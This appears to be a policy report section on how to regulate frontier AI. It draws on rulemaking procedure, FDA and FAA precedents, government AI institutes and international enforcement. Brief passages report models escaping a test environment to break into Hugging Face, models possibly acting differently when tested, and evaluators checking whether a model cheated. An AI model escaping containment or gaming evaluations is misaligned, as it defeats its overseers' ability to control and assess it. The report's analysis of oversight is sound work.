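Some rules age much faster than others. For example, falling prices would soon have outdated the fixed cost threshold in California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047. A rule that names a particular capability, such as completing a certain hacking test, could go out of date within months. A duty to test each new model for serious dangers, report the results and keep the records would last much longer, because it doesn't depend on what models can do this year.

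The tests still go out of date. In May 2026, only fourteen months after introducing the measure, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Running an evaluation also takes METR at least one to two weeks, because tasks break and staff must check whether the model cheated. A 30-day review leaves little time to start again if something goes wrong.

An agency could put the lasting duty in a formal rule and list the current tests in guidance, which it can change without a comment period. That would solve much of the timing problem, but the guidance would then contain many of the important decisions. A developer might fail a test that officials added the previous month, and the public might never learn that officials had dropped another. A flexible rule gives officials more discretion, so it needs stronger checks on how they use it.

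### What happens when agencies skip the comment period

Agencies already have ways to move faster. The 2026 GAO study counted 1,177 major rules (those with the largest economic effects) issued between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies issued 128 of them without first publishing a proposal. Twelve were "direct final rules", which an agency withdraws if anyone submits a serious objection, so they suit only uncontroversial matters. The other 116 were "interim final rules", on which agencies usually take public comment only after issuing them. Agencies cited the good cause exception for 82 of these, and for most of the rest they relied on other exceptions in the APA or on statutes that let them skip the proposal.

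Agencies used these faster procedures to issue three to ten rules a year before the COVID-19 pandemic, then 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021. The number then fell back to about its earlier level. This is encouraging because it suggests that agencies can use an emergency procedure heavily without keeping the habit, but AI development is unlikely to recede as the pandemic did.

Companies may have to comply with an interim final rule at once, while the agency collects comments. The agency typically promises to answer the important ones in a later final rule. GAO found that agencies asked for comments on 115 of the 116 interim rules and received some on 109. They later issued final versions of 52, and for 49 of those they documented how they had considered the comments. The Department of Education, for example, changed a rule on cancelling disabled borrowers' student loans after receiving comments.

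The agencies did not follow the other 64 with final rules. Some of the 64 may have been temporary measures that needed no second version, but GAO had no final rules in which to check whether the agencies had dealt with the comments. It also did not judge whether the agencies' claims of good cause were justified.

Comments that come after a rule takes effect are too late to prevent a mistake. To correct one, officials have to admit to it, and companies that have paid to comply may not want another change. Agencies also provide less information when they move quickly. Only a third of the interim rules responding to COVID-19 reported their expected costs and benefits, compared with 93% of interim rules from before the pandemic. That left courts and members of Congress with less information for assessing the COVID-19 rules.

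### The proposal to exempt AI licensing

Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress must exempt AI licensing from much of the normal procedure. They want regulators to be able to block a dangerous model before release, and they think rules about what counts as dangerous will need frequent revision. Both work at organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, Alex Mark at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

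The White House office that examines major rules may take 90 days to review a proposal and another 90 to review the final version. Between those reviews, the public ordinarily gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 on a complex rule. Together, these steps can take seven months to a year, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments.

The Paperwork Reduction Act adds another delay. An agency needs White House approval to put identical questions to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher estimate that the process takes up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. An agency might have to repeat it each time it changed its safety questions. The officials GAO interviewed for its 2009 study also named this law as one of the more demanding requirements, so there is a good case for exempting a short list of questions to frontier developers.

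The case for dropping notice and comment altogether is weaker, because doing so would remove less of the delay than its supporters might hope. In GAO's sixteen cases, about three-fifths of the time passed before the agency published a proposal. According to Legal Planet, White House review accounts for about 6% of the time that economically significant rules take, and nobody has good evidence on how much each cause of delay contributes. Officials may spend most of their time collecting data, negotiating with other departments or waiting for a politically convenient moment, and an exemption from public comment would not change any of that.

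It also wouldn't free an agency from the need to justify its rules. Mark and Scher acknowledge that under *State Farm*, the 1983 airbag case, an agency must support its criteria with evidence and explain them. They expect AI to change faster than an agency can gather that evidence. If they are right, the agency needs more engineers and better access to the models. Public comments could even help, since developers and outside researchers know things that the agency doesn't.

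AI tools could shorten the research and drafting. Skerry's *Don't Believe the Hype* (2026), a memo for Public Citizen, opposes using them in rulemaking, partly because models make factual errors. It also cites critics who fear that agencies will let AI read the comments and write the replies without engaging with the comments. An agency that did this would satisfy the notice and comment requirement but lose most of the value of taking comments.

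Without an exemption from Congress, an AI agency would have to persuade courts that it had good cause to skip public notice and comment. Mark and Scher point to a case in which the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a 2003 rule on revoking pilots' certificates, which two agencies had issued without notice in response to the September 11 attacks more than a year earlier. But the same court wrote in 2012 that the good-cause exception should be "narrowly construed and only reluctantly countenanced". In that case, the EPA had skipped public comment on a rule that let Navistar, a truck-engine maker, pay a penalty and keep selling engines that exceeded an emissions limit. Navistar's competitors sued, and the court struck down the rule within about five months. A rushed AI rule could help a favoured developer in the same way.

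Rapid progress in AI is also permanent rather than a sudden emergency. If it always counted as good cause, an AI agency would never have to consult anyone before making a rule. A specific exemption from Congress would at least make legislators responsible for that choice. Congress granted such an exemption in 2020, when it told the Small Business Administration to write rules for pandemic loans without prior notice, and the agency issued 30 major rules that way. But that programme was temporary and lent to companies that wanted the loans, whereas licensing would restrict companies for as long as the law lasted.

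Mark and Scher expect the licensing process to protect developers, who could contest a refusal. It would not protect people whom a dangerous model might harm, or researchers who think the agency has chosen a useless test. An exemption from notice and comment would also let officials weaken safety rules as quickly as strengthen them. In April 2025 President Trump directed agencies to use the good cause exception, where it applied, to repeal regulations without notice and comment. A future president who wanted to help AI developers could use an exemption to remove their testing duties overnight.

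A short comment period would keep most of the benefit. The APA sets no minimum length, so an agency could publish a change to its tests and accept comments for two weeks. That is about an eighth of one doubling time, and far less time than the agency will have spent preparing the change. In an emergency, such as evidence that a model already in use can help people make a biological weapon, the agency should be able to act the same day and explain its decision soon afterwards.

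### Checks that work after the agency acts

If an agency acts first, the checks that come afterwards have to work quickly or reliably. The most familiar is the sunset clause, which ends a power or a rule on a fixed date unless someone renews it. After the September 11 attacks, Congress set an end date of December 2005 for many of the surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act. Legislators had to debate the powers again, and in 2006 they made most of them permanent. A sunset clause ensures that Congress has to decide whether to renew a power, but Congress can do so without looking closely at how officials have used it.

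If a power can be renewed without a vote, it won't lapse by accident when Congress is too divided to hold one, but renewal becomes too easy. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the president notifies Congress and publishes a notice that it will continue. Presidents kept one emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, in force for more than four decades. For frontier AI, renewal could depend on a condition that officials might fail to meet, such as publishing an account of every order they issued and having an outside auditor find that the account is complete.

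Sunsets may be more useful for individual rules. Congress could let an AI agency issue an interim rule immediately but have the rule expire after six months unless the agency answered the comments and issued a final version. Officials could then no longer leave comments unanswered indefinitely, as they may have done with some of the 64 rules in GAO's study. The workplace safety agency can already issue an emergency standard without notice, and the law gives it six months to produce a permanent one. But it has averaged twelve years for each economically significant rule, according to Public Citizen, so Congress would have to provide enough staff to make a six-month limit realistic.

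Courts can also move quickly when the stakes are high. In November 2021 the workplace safety agency used its emergency power to make large employers require vaccination or regular testing, and the Supreme Court blocked the rule ten weeks later. Other cases move too slowly to matter. The government's mask mandate for public transport had been in force for more than a year when a federal trial court struck it down in April 2022, partly because officials had not shown good cause for skipping public comment. The dispute became moot before an appeals court could settle it.

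Wartime price controls offer a closer model for frontier AI than ordinary litigation does. The Office of Price Administration could make its price limits effective immediately. A business that objected filed a protest with the agency, which had to respond by a fixed deadline and explain any refusal. The business could then go to a special federal court that heard only these cases. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Yakus*. It let the agency act quickly and still gave businesses an answer, but it was harsh. The special court could not suspend a price limit while considering a case, and a business that failed to use this procedure could not challenge the limit later, even as a defendant in a criminal trial.

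A court for AI licensing could have the same fixed deadlines without those restrictions. It is harder to settle what should happen while the judges decide. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, nobody can recall them, so a short hold before publication is usually safer. But if the agency wrongly orders a developer to withdraw a model that people already use, the developer could go out of business before it wins in court. The judges should be able to suspend a withdrawal order when the agency cannot point to evidence of serious danger.

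Deadlines for officials to explain their orders need consequences. R Street Institute's *Congress, not agencies, to blame for regulation delays* reports that over twenty years, agencies met only half of the deadlines Congress set for completing rules. A deadline would be more effective if an order lapsed automatically when officials failed to explain it on time. Explaining one order is a much smaller job than completing a major rule, so officials would have less excuse for being late.

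### Whether a ten-year delay would be tolerable

In the American cases from 1887 to 1983, the check on a new power often came two to thirteen years after the power itself, and in one case seventeen years after. A country could survive such a delay in the 1930s partly because the agencies' work was slow and spread over many industries. A frontier AI agency would deal with a handful of companies, and an order delaying one of them by a few months could decide which led the market. Officials who could issue such orders for ten years without general rules on evidence and appeals might reshape the industry before anybody corrected them. This danger would be serious even if time horizons stopped doubling.

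Congress can put appeals, reporting duties and an expiry date in the law that creates the agency, before any abuses occur. The Freedom of Information Act, for example, was already in force when the EPA opened. But an AI agency that had to win a full trial before each order would be as weak as the railroad commission was in 1897. Congress could also try to slow the technology, as the pace limits in the draft SAFE AI Act would allow, but the officials who set those limits would need checks too.

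Not every check has to keep pace with AI. An appeal against an order to withdraw a model is of little use after two years, but an investigation into why officials gave the order can still expose a favour or a lie. It can do so only if the agency had to keep the test results, the messages and a record of who made the decision from the first day, because an auditor cannot recreate them two years later.

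## Whether a regulator can oversee firms that know more than it does

An agency would learn most of what it knows about a frontier model from the company that built it. Regulators in other industries have long had the same problem. Railroads knew their own costs far better than the Interstate Commerce Commission did, and makers of drugs and aircraft have always known more about their products than the officials who approve them. The atomic energy programme was a rare exception because the government itself had the expertise.

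Sometimes a company knows more than its regulator because it keeps secrets, and a duty to disclose can deal with that. At other times the company doesn't know either, because nobody has made it find out. Hadfield describes both problems in frontier AI. The worst recent failure in aircraft certification came from secrecy, whereas drug law grew mainly out of ignorance shared by companies and regulators.

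### How drug companies came to produce evidence

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let federal officials inspect medicines already on sale and remove those that were adulterated or mislabelled, but companies did not need permission to sell new ones. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, describes a consequence. In the summer of 1937, Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company, developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep throat. After the company's laboratory checked its flavour, appearance and smell, Massengill shipped 633 crates.

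After doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths among patients who had taken the mixture, an American Medical Association laboratory became the first to test it for toxicity and found that it contained a poison used as antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the rest, but more than 100 people died. The agency could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which implied that the mixture contained alcohol, and it didn't.

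Massengill had never checked whether its drug was poisonous, so it had no secret to disclose. A 1938 law therefore made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had 60 days to object, and if it did nothing the company could go ahead. When an American company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide, Frances Kelsey at the FDA delayed approval by repeatedly asking for more evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad and in 17 in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors. In 1962 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days, required the FDA's explicit approval before a drug could be sold, and made companies prove through clinical trials that a drug worked.

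The FDA then had outside scientists re-examine drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938. Of roughly 3,400 products, more than 1,000 turned out to be ineffective. Doctors had prescribed them for years, and the manufacturers had no reason to run trials that would have shown they didn't work. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a motive to study them. On this view, the FDA mainly produces knowledge that companies, doctors and insurers use.

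This took scientific progress as well as the law. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, stress that the FDA's standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and statistics. (Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has written a history of the agency.) More than half a century passed between the 1906 law and the 1962 amendments, and two disasters helped push Congress to act. The FDA could require well-designed clinical trials in 1962 because scientists by then knew how to run them.

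Approval regulation requires companies to test their products and lets the regulator refuse them, and each of these makes the other more effective. A company that wants to sell will usually be satisfied with less evidence than the regulator, so the prospect of refusal makes it test more. Drug companies also earn most of their profit from their newest products, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. The regulator loses much of this leverage after approval. One study that Carpenter and Ezell cite tracked 85 follow-up studies that companies had promised when the FDA approved their new drugs in 2008, and found that they had completed 26 of them five years later.

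### The conditions for approval regulation

Carpenter and Ezell ask what makes regulatory approval of drugs possible, and whether frontier AI has the same features. They take no position on whether approval is the best way to regulate drugs.

An agency needs an identifiable product to approve. A drug is the same molecule in every pharmacy, but a customer can retrain an AI model on new data or connect it to tools that let it do more, and either change may alter the risk. It is then unclear whether the approval still holds, or whether reports of harm from one version apply to another. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The rule is clear, but a modification that uses far less computation can remove a model's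 safeguards.

Unlike a failed drug on a shelf, a trained model can also be dangerous before anybody sells it. Thieves can steal it, and it can do damage itself during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after getting outside their test environment. Approval before release would have come too late to prevent this. *Certified Safe* would start oversight earlier, by requiring a permit for any training run above a set amount of computation. The company would have to predict the model's abilities in advance and agree on security measures. During training, the company and the regulator would list the requirements for release and plan an experiment to test each one.

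The firms that build the leading models are easy to identify, but far more companies put those models into products. These companies often lack the information they need to test the models they use. Drug law can leave much of the responsibility for safe use to doctors, who need a licence and can lose it, but AI has no comparable profession.

Carpenter and Ezell were most doubtful about the condition that tests can measure risk. Drug regulators mostly know which harms to look for. Liver damage, for example, has standard measurements, and large trials show how often it occurs. With AI, nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the worst harms or be sure of having listed them all. Red teams test only for the dangers they have thought of. Financial stress tests before 2008 had the same weakness, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

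Testing has improved since 2024, mainly in measuring what models can do. METR introduced its time horizons in 2025. In October 2026, the data company Scale released DualChem, a test it made with the US government's AI testing centre to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Such scores are stand-ins for actual harm. Drug regulators also use stand-ins, and often approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. But they can later compare tumour shrinkage with survival. Nobody has the data to compare a chemistry score with the frequency of chemical attacks, and collecting it would require attacks to happen.

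A further complication is that an AI model, unlike a patient's liver in a drug trial, may react differently when a regulator is watching. Carpenter and Ezell warned that training might teach a model to behave well in tests and differently in use. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested.

Officials must also be able to see that testing has taken place. A drug company has to notify the FDA before it tries a new drug on people, and hospitals and outside statisticians take part in the trial. An AI developer can run its tests in private and choose which results to publish. The law has moved furthest on this problem. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers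 up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A developer that hides its results from European officials now risks a large fine.

It is harder to ensure that a regulator can see frontier models being developed. Most companies don't try to sell illegal drugs, because it is difficult to do so through ordinary pharmacies and insurers. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the owners of the enormous data centres needed to train frontier models could report large training runs. European law already requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching a certain amount of training computation. That rule still relies on developers to report themselves, and neither arrangement would reveal how a company uses a finished model internally.

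The last condition is that the industry be small enough to watch. High training costs have helped by keeping the number of frontier developers low. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent models with published weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A regulator that refused to approve a model because of its hacking ability might protect the public for only half a year, unless it also had some control over the companies that publish weights.

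Carpenter and Ezell wrote that the greatest obstacles were the difficulty of enforcing tests and restrictions and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Regulators' new powers in Europe have made enforcement easier, at least on paper, but the indicators have improved much less. An agency could now make a developer run a demanding set of tests and hand over the results, as the FDA does. A pass would mean only that the model had not shown the dangers the agency thought to test for, which would not justify calling it safe. The tests would still be worth having, and they could produce knowledge that nobody would otherwise have paid for. The AI Now Institute concludes that FDA methods suit particular uses of AI better than the general models underneath them, for which it suggests looking to financial regulation instead.

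### A search for better precedents

Most people choose a historical comparison because it comes to mind. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tried a more systematic method. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, scored US federal agencies on five features that they thought an AI regulator would need:

- the number of binding words, such as "shall" and "must", in the agency's regulations
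- the share of its employees with a doctorate
- the fines it had imposed since 2000 on companies now in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms
- how often its regulations used terms for assessing risk
- how often they used terms for assessing uncertainty

They dropped a sixth measure, attention to rare catastrophes, because they could not get valid results for it. They interviewed five experts as a rough check on the remaining measures.

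The EPA ranked first by a wide margin, scoring 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Federal Reserve scored 0.54, and the average agency scored 0.03. Most of the agencies ranked just below the EPA were financial regulators, which fits AI Now's suggestion. The top 5% also included the offices that license nuclear plants and commercial space launches.

The survey offers these agencies as candidates for study without endorsing their methods. Its word counts need particular care. The FDA ranked at the bottom for uncertainty, although clinical trials are largely a way to measure it. The survey also missed the FDA's habit of stopping sales instead of imposing fines. The Securities and Exchange Commission ranked at the top for enforcement against large companies but only at the 73rd percentile for doctorates. An agency may therefore be able to confront powerful firms without a staff of scientists, though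 the doctorate measure leaves out much of what lawyers and accountants know.

None of the five measures shows whether an agency understood what it was approving. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approved the Boeing 737 MAX, scored at the 98th percentile for both binding rules and attention to uncertainty.

### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

*Certified Safe* takes the FAA's process for approving aircraft designs as its main model. It calls the process remarkably successful because American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died when two American-certified 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019.

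The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part of an aircraft, so for decades it has authorised private engineers, including manufacturers' employees, to do some of the work. It used to appoint these people individually, and they reported to FAA staff. A 2005 rule let it authorise a whole company instead, and the company then chose and managed the employees who certified its designs on the government's behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 people at Boeing had this role, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. Private regulators in a regulatory market would at least be separate from the companies they assessed.

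The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier versions, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot, and a false reading from a single sensor could trigger it. During development Boeing made the software considerably more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but key FAA engineers kept working from a description of the weaker version. A Boeing pilot also persuaded FAA officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In both crashes a faulty reading triggered the software repeatedly until the crew lost control.

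An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it properly, and that Boeing's certifying employees faced undue pressure. The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees with duties to the FAA knew about the test result but did not tell the agency.

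Secrecy explains only part of the failure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour. After the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash followed within five months. The FAA had full power of approval throughout, but it lacked independent knowledge and, at important moments, the will to use the knowledge it had.

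Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with those employees face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the controls without the pilot. Before the FAA delegates work on such systems, it must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had made retaliation harder, but that it was still possible.

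A developer that tests its own model for an AI agency would be in much the same position as Boeing. The aviation precedent is a reason for the agency to examine the newest and least understood features itself, which requires staff who can do so.

### What government AI institutes can do

In the United States that work falls to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. Its budget is $10 million a year, while *Certified Safe* put the cost of training a single leading model at more than $100 million in 2024. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. It has also stopped publishing its research. The center has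 depended largely on developers' agreement for access to their models.

Congress has begun to consider giving the centre more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee unanimously approved a bill in June to establish the centre by law with $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered amendments to raise the sum to $100 million and remove the cap on how many specialist experts the centre could hire. He withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Pay is also a constraint, since the main federal salary scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025 and leading AI companies pay senior researchers several times as much.

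Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. HM Treasury announced another £120 million for it in October (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The institute advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000 in 2025, which is high for the British civil service but low for the industry. It still publishes evaluations and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. But it sees unreleased models because companies let it, and a developer it criticised too harshly might delay or refuse access the next time.

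Unlike the British institute, the European Union's AI Office has the legal power to demand technical documents, inspect a model, order changes and impose fines. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office started quickly for a new regulator, sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But a month earlier its position had been plainly weak. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the law, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

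Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners across American government agencies, who can draw on hundreds of figures that each bank reports every quarter. Frontier AI has far fewer companies than banking, so an AI regulator would not need nearly that many. A few hundred well-paid specialists with a legal right of access might be enough to understand five developers, but no government has assembled such a team yet.

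### When courts check the company's judgment

Courts review an agency's decision on the agency's record. If the company designed the tests, ran them and wrote up the results, a judge may in effect be reviewing the company's judgment. The FAA's file on the 737 MAX contained the required safety assessments, and a judge reading it would have had little reason to object. The missing facts were in Boeing's emails and simulator records. Caputo's proposed dossier would have the same problem if an agency filled it with material from the developer and nobody checked the original test data.

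Congress found out more because it didn't rely on the FAA alone. The House committee obtained about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA and others, but only after two crashes. A law on frontier AI could give auditors and courts access to a developer's raw test results from the start, including any the developer chose not to submit. Judges would need to keep trade secrets sealed, as they already do in commercial cases.

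Developers are also much more likely to sue than the people a model might harm are, so an agency that fears losing in court has a reason to approve doubtful cases. Public scandal pushes agencies to be stricter, as it did with the FDA after thalidomide. Which pressure is stronger will depend on whether outsiders can see the evidence.

This matters for regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials who get all their information from a company may come to share its view of what is reasonable. Money and careers can strengthen the effect. Drug companies pay fees that support the FDA's reviews, and AI Now objects that the agency has to account to those companies for its budget. AI Now also criticises the movement of staff between the FDA and the industry. Congress could avoid the budget problem for AI by setting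 a compulsory fee in law and giving the companies no say in how the agency spends it.

Hiring more experts makes an agency less dependent on the firms it regulates but can increase its ties to industry. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes, who both work for the AI company Norm Ai, urge agencies to recruit engineers and AI researchers, including from private companies. The advice is still sound, because without such staff, officials would have to rely on developers' explanations of their own models and couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones. Rules that bar recruits from working on their former employer's models, or from returning to that employer soon after leaving the agency, would limit the harm from industry ties.

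Disagreement among rival experts can also help a regulator. The FDA asks committees of outside scientists to discuss difficult drugs, usually in public, and their disagreements can expose a weak application. An AI agency could pay two or three groups to test the same model separately and publish their disagreements. It should also check who owns each group. Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, the year before Scale published DualChem with the US centre. Meta's stake is a good reason to have another group write the next test, though it isn't evidence that DualChem is biased.

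Published evaluations let outsiders notice what an agency has missed or softened. Some details, such as which questions drew useful answers about making a weapon, should stay secret, but that does not justify withholding the methods and overall scores. Members of Congress began asking in August why the US centre had stopped releasing its reports. Two months later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Some think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Others fear the White House could mute its findings to please the industry. If the centre were still publishing its reports, outsiders could check which view is right.

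Whistleblower protection deals most directly with secrets like Boeing's, since several employees knew what the FAA needed to hear. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger protection for people in AI companies, and the EU's AI Office now runs a confidential channel for people who work with developers. Such channels can't reveal a danger that nobody has tested for. They also fail if they lead only to the agency, because managers at the FAA had already overruled some of its own engineers who raised concerns. Agency staff in that position need a protected way to reach an inspector general or Congress.

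## Whether national checks reach a technology that operates worldwide

Congress could question Boeing and the FAA about the 737 MAX because both are American. It has no such power over an AI developer in Hangzhou, even if anyone in the United States can download that developer's models. A national regulator may therefore be unable to control foreign developers or the people who use their work. Governments can extend their reach by acting together, but they may then hand important decisions to officials whom no country's courts or voters control.

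### How earlier regulators worked across borders

According to GAO, 73% of the establishments making active ingredients for the American drug market and 52% of those making finished drugs were overseas in March 2021. The FDA cannot enter an Indian factory without the owner's consent. But it can block the factory's products at the American border, including when the owner refuses an inspection, so manufacturers that want to sell to Americans let inspectors in.

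Control of the border gives an agency leverage over foreign manufacturers, but not knowledge of what happens in their factories. In 2008 officials linked dozens of deaths to contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, from a Chinese plant that the FDA had never inspected because it had confused the plant with another of a similar name. Foreign inspections are also hard to staff. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) counts 621 foreign and 444 domestic inspections in the 2023 fiscal year, 36% fewer in total than in 2019. Investigators can spend up to three-quarters of their time travelling, and their vacancy rate rose from 9% to 16% between November 2021 and June 2024. The FDA makes up for some of the missing inspections with reports from foreign regulators it trusts.

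People can use a foreign AI model over the internet or download a copy without it passing through customs. A government can put pressure on app stores, cloud companies and business customers, but this works much better against a commercial service than against a model that people can download.

Civil aviation relies more on trust between governments. The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets minimum standards. Each country certifies its own aircraft and airlines, and other countries accept the certificates if the issuing country meets the standards. ICAO audits countries but cannot ground an aircraft, so national authorities impose the penalties. In January 2014 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded India's safety rating because India's aviation authority did not meet the standards. Indian airlines could not add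 flights to the United States until the FAA restored the rating fifteen months later.

National safety checks work for international aviation because aircraft have to land where officials can inspect them, and because every country wants its airlines to be able to land elsewhere. An AI developer that sells to foreign businesses has a similar interest in getting other countries to accept its safety tests, but a developer that gives its model away has much less to lose if they refuse.

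The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors, has set standards for international banks since the 1970s without a treaty. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005), in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, observe that its agreements are not legally binding but can be highly effective. The 1988 agreement called for banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Japanese banks were then expanding abroad with lower capital ratios. The United States and Britain had agreed on a common standard in 1987, and Japan had reason to fear that its banks would have to meet it anyway to do business in New York and London.

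Regulators also shared an interest, since each worried that strict rules at home would send business to laxer countries. The supply of advanced chips is a bottleneck for frontier AI comparable to those two cities. But so far, the worry about losing business has mostly been an argument for each country to loosen its own rules.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so it can judge whether a discrepancy is serious. Countries accepted inspection partly in return for civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union supported the system because neither wanted more countries to have the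 bomb. But inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, because they mainly visited sites that Iraq had declared.

The data centres that train frontier models are like nuclear plants in that they are expensive, use a great deal of electricity, and would be hard to hide. Inspectors could plausibly count chips and watch for large training runs. They could do much less after training, because a finished model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. Nuclear inspectors also treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and AI has no equivalent threshold. The amount of computation used in training is a rough substitute, but developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount.

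### Foreign developers and open weights

The European Union relies on market access much as the FDA does. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and foreign developers must generally appoint a representative in the EU. Because developers tend to sell the same model everywhere, a test done for European officials can also protect people in Brazil. But a company may choose to stay out of the market. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU models that process both images and text, citing unpredictable regulation, in a dispute mainly about data protection.

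An Italian case from January 2025 shows the limits of restricting a Chinese developer's access to a national market. Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how its chatbot used personal data, and the company answered that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, so an Italian company could still run the model on its own computers. The order may have been enough to protect privacy, since a model run locally need not send users' data to China, but it would not be enough if the concern were that R1 could help someone make a weapon.

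The AI Act also exempts free and open-source models from several duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a fragment of a word) times the number of tokens in its training data. For DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek developed R1, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. The European Commission can designate a smaller model if its abilities justify it, but by then people around the world may already have copies.

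China regulates its own developers, but its rules don't fill this gap. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and political content is among the main concerns. Developers that offer no such service are exempt.

Governments can still regulate most ordinary uses of an open model. If a law penalised businesses for using unregistered models, as Hadfield proposes, a bank would probably comply wherever the developer was based, but a criminal or a hostile government would not. For the most dangerous uses, testing closed models may be more useful for warning people than for preventing misuse. Open models still trail closed ones at cyber tasks, so a regulator that learns what a closed model can do has a few months to help hospitals and power companies prepare.

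The United States tried to use its position in the chip supply to control who could build frontier models. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes a regulation that the Biden administration published in January 2025. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy none. Most other countries faced limits, which they could raise by meeting security standards or reaching an understanding with Washington. As with nuclear technology, a country would get access in return for safeguards.

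The AI Diffusion Rule was the first to restrict exports of model weights. Companies could not send the weights of the largest closed models to embargoed countries. In other countries outside the allied group, only companies headquartered in allied countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. The rule protected closed models from theft, but it exempted open-weight models, so it did not stop a developer from publishing the weights of a comparable model.

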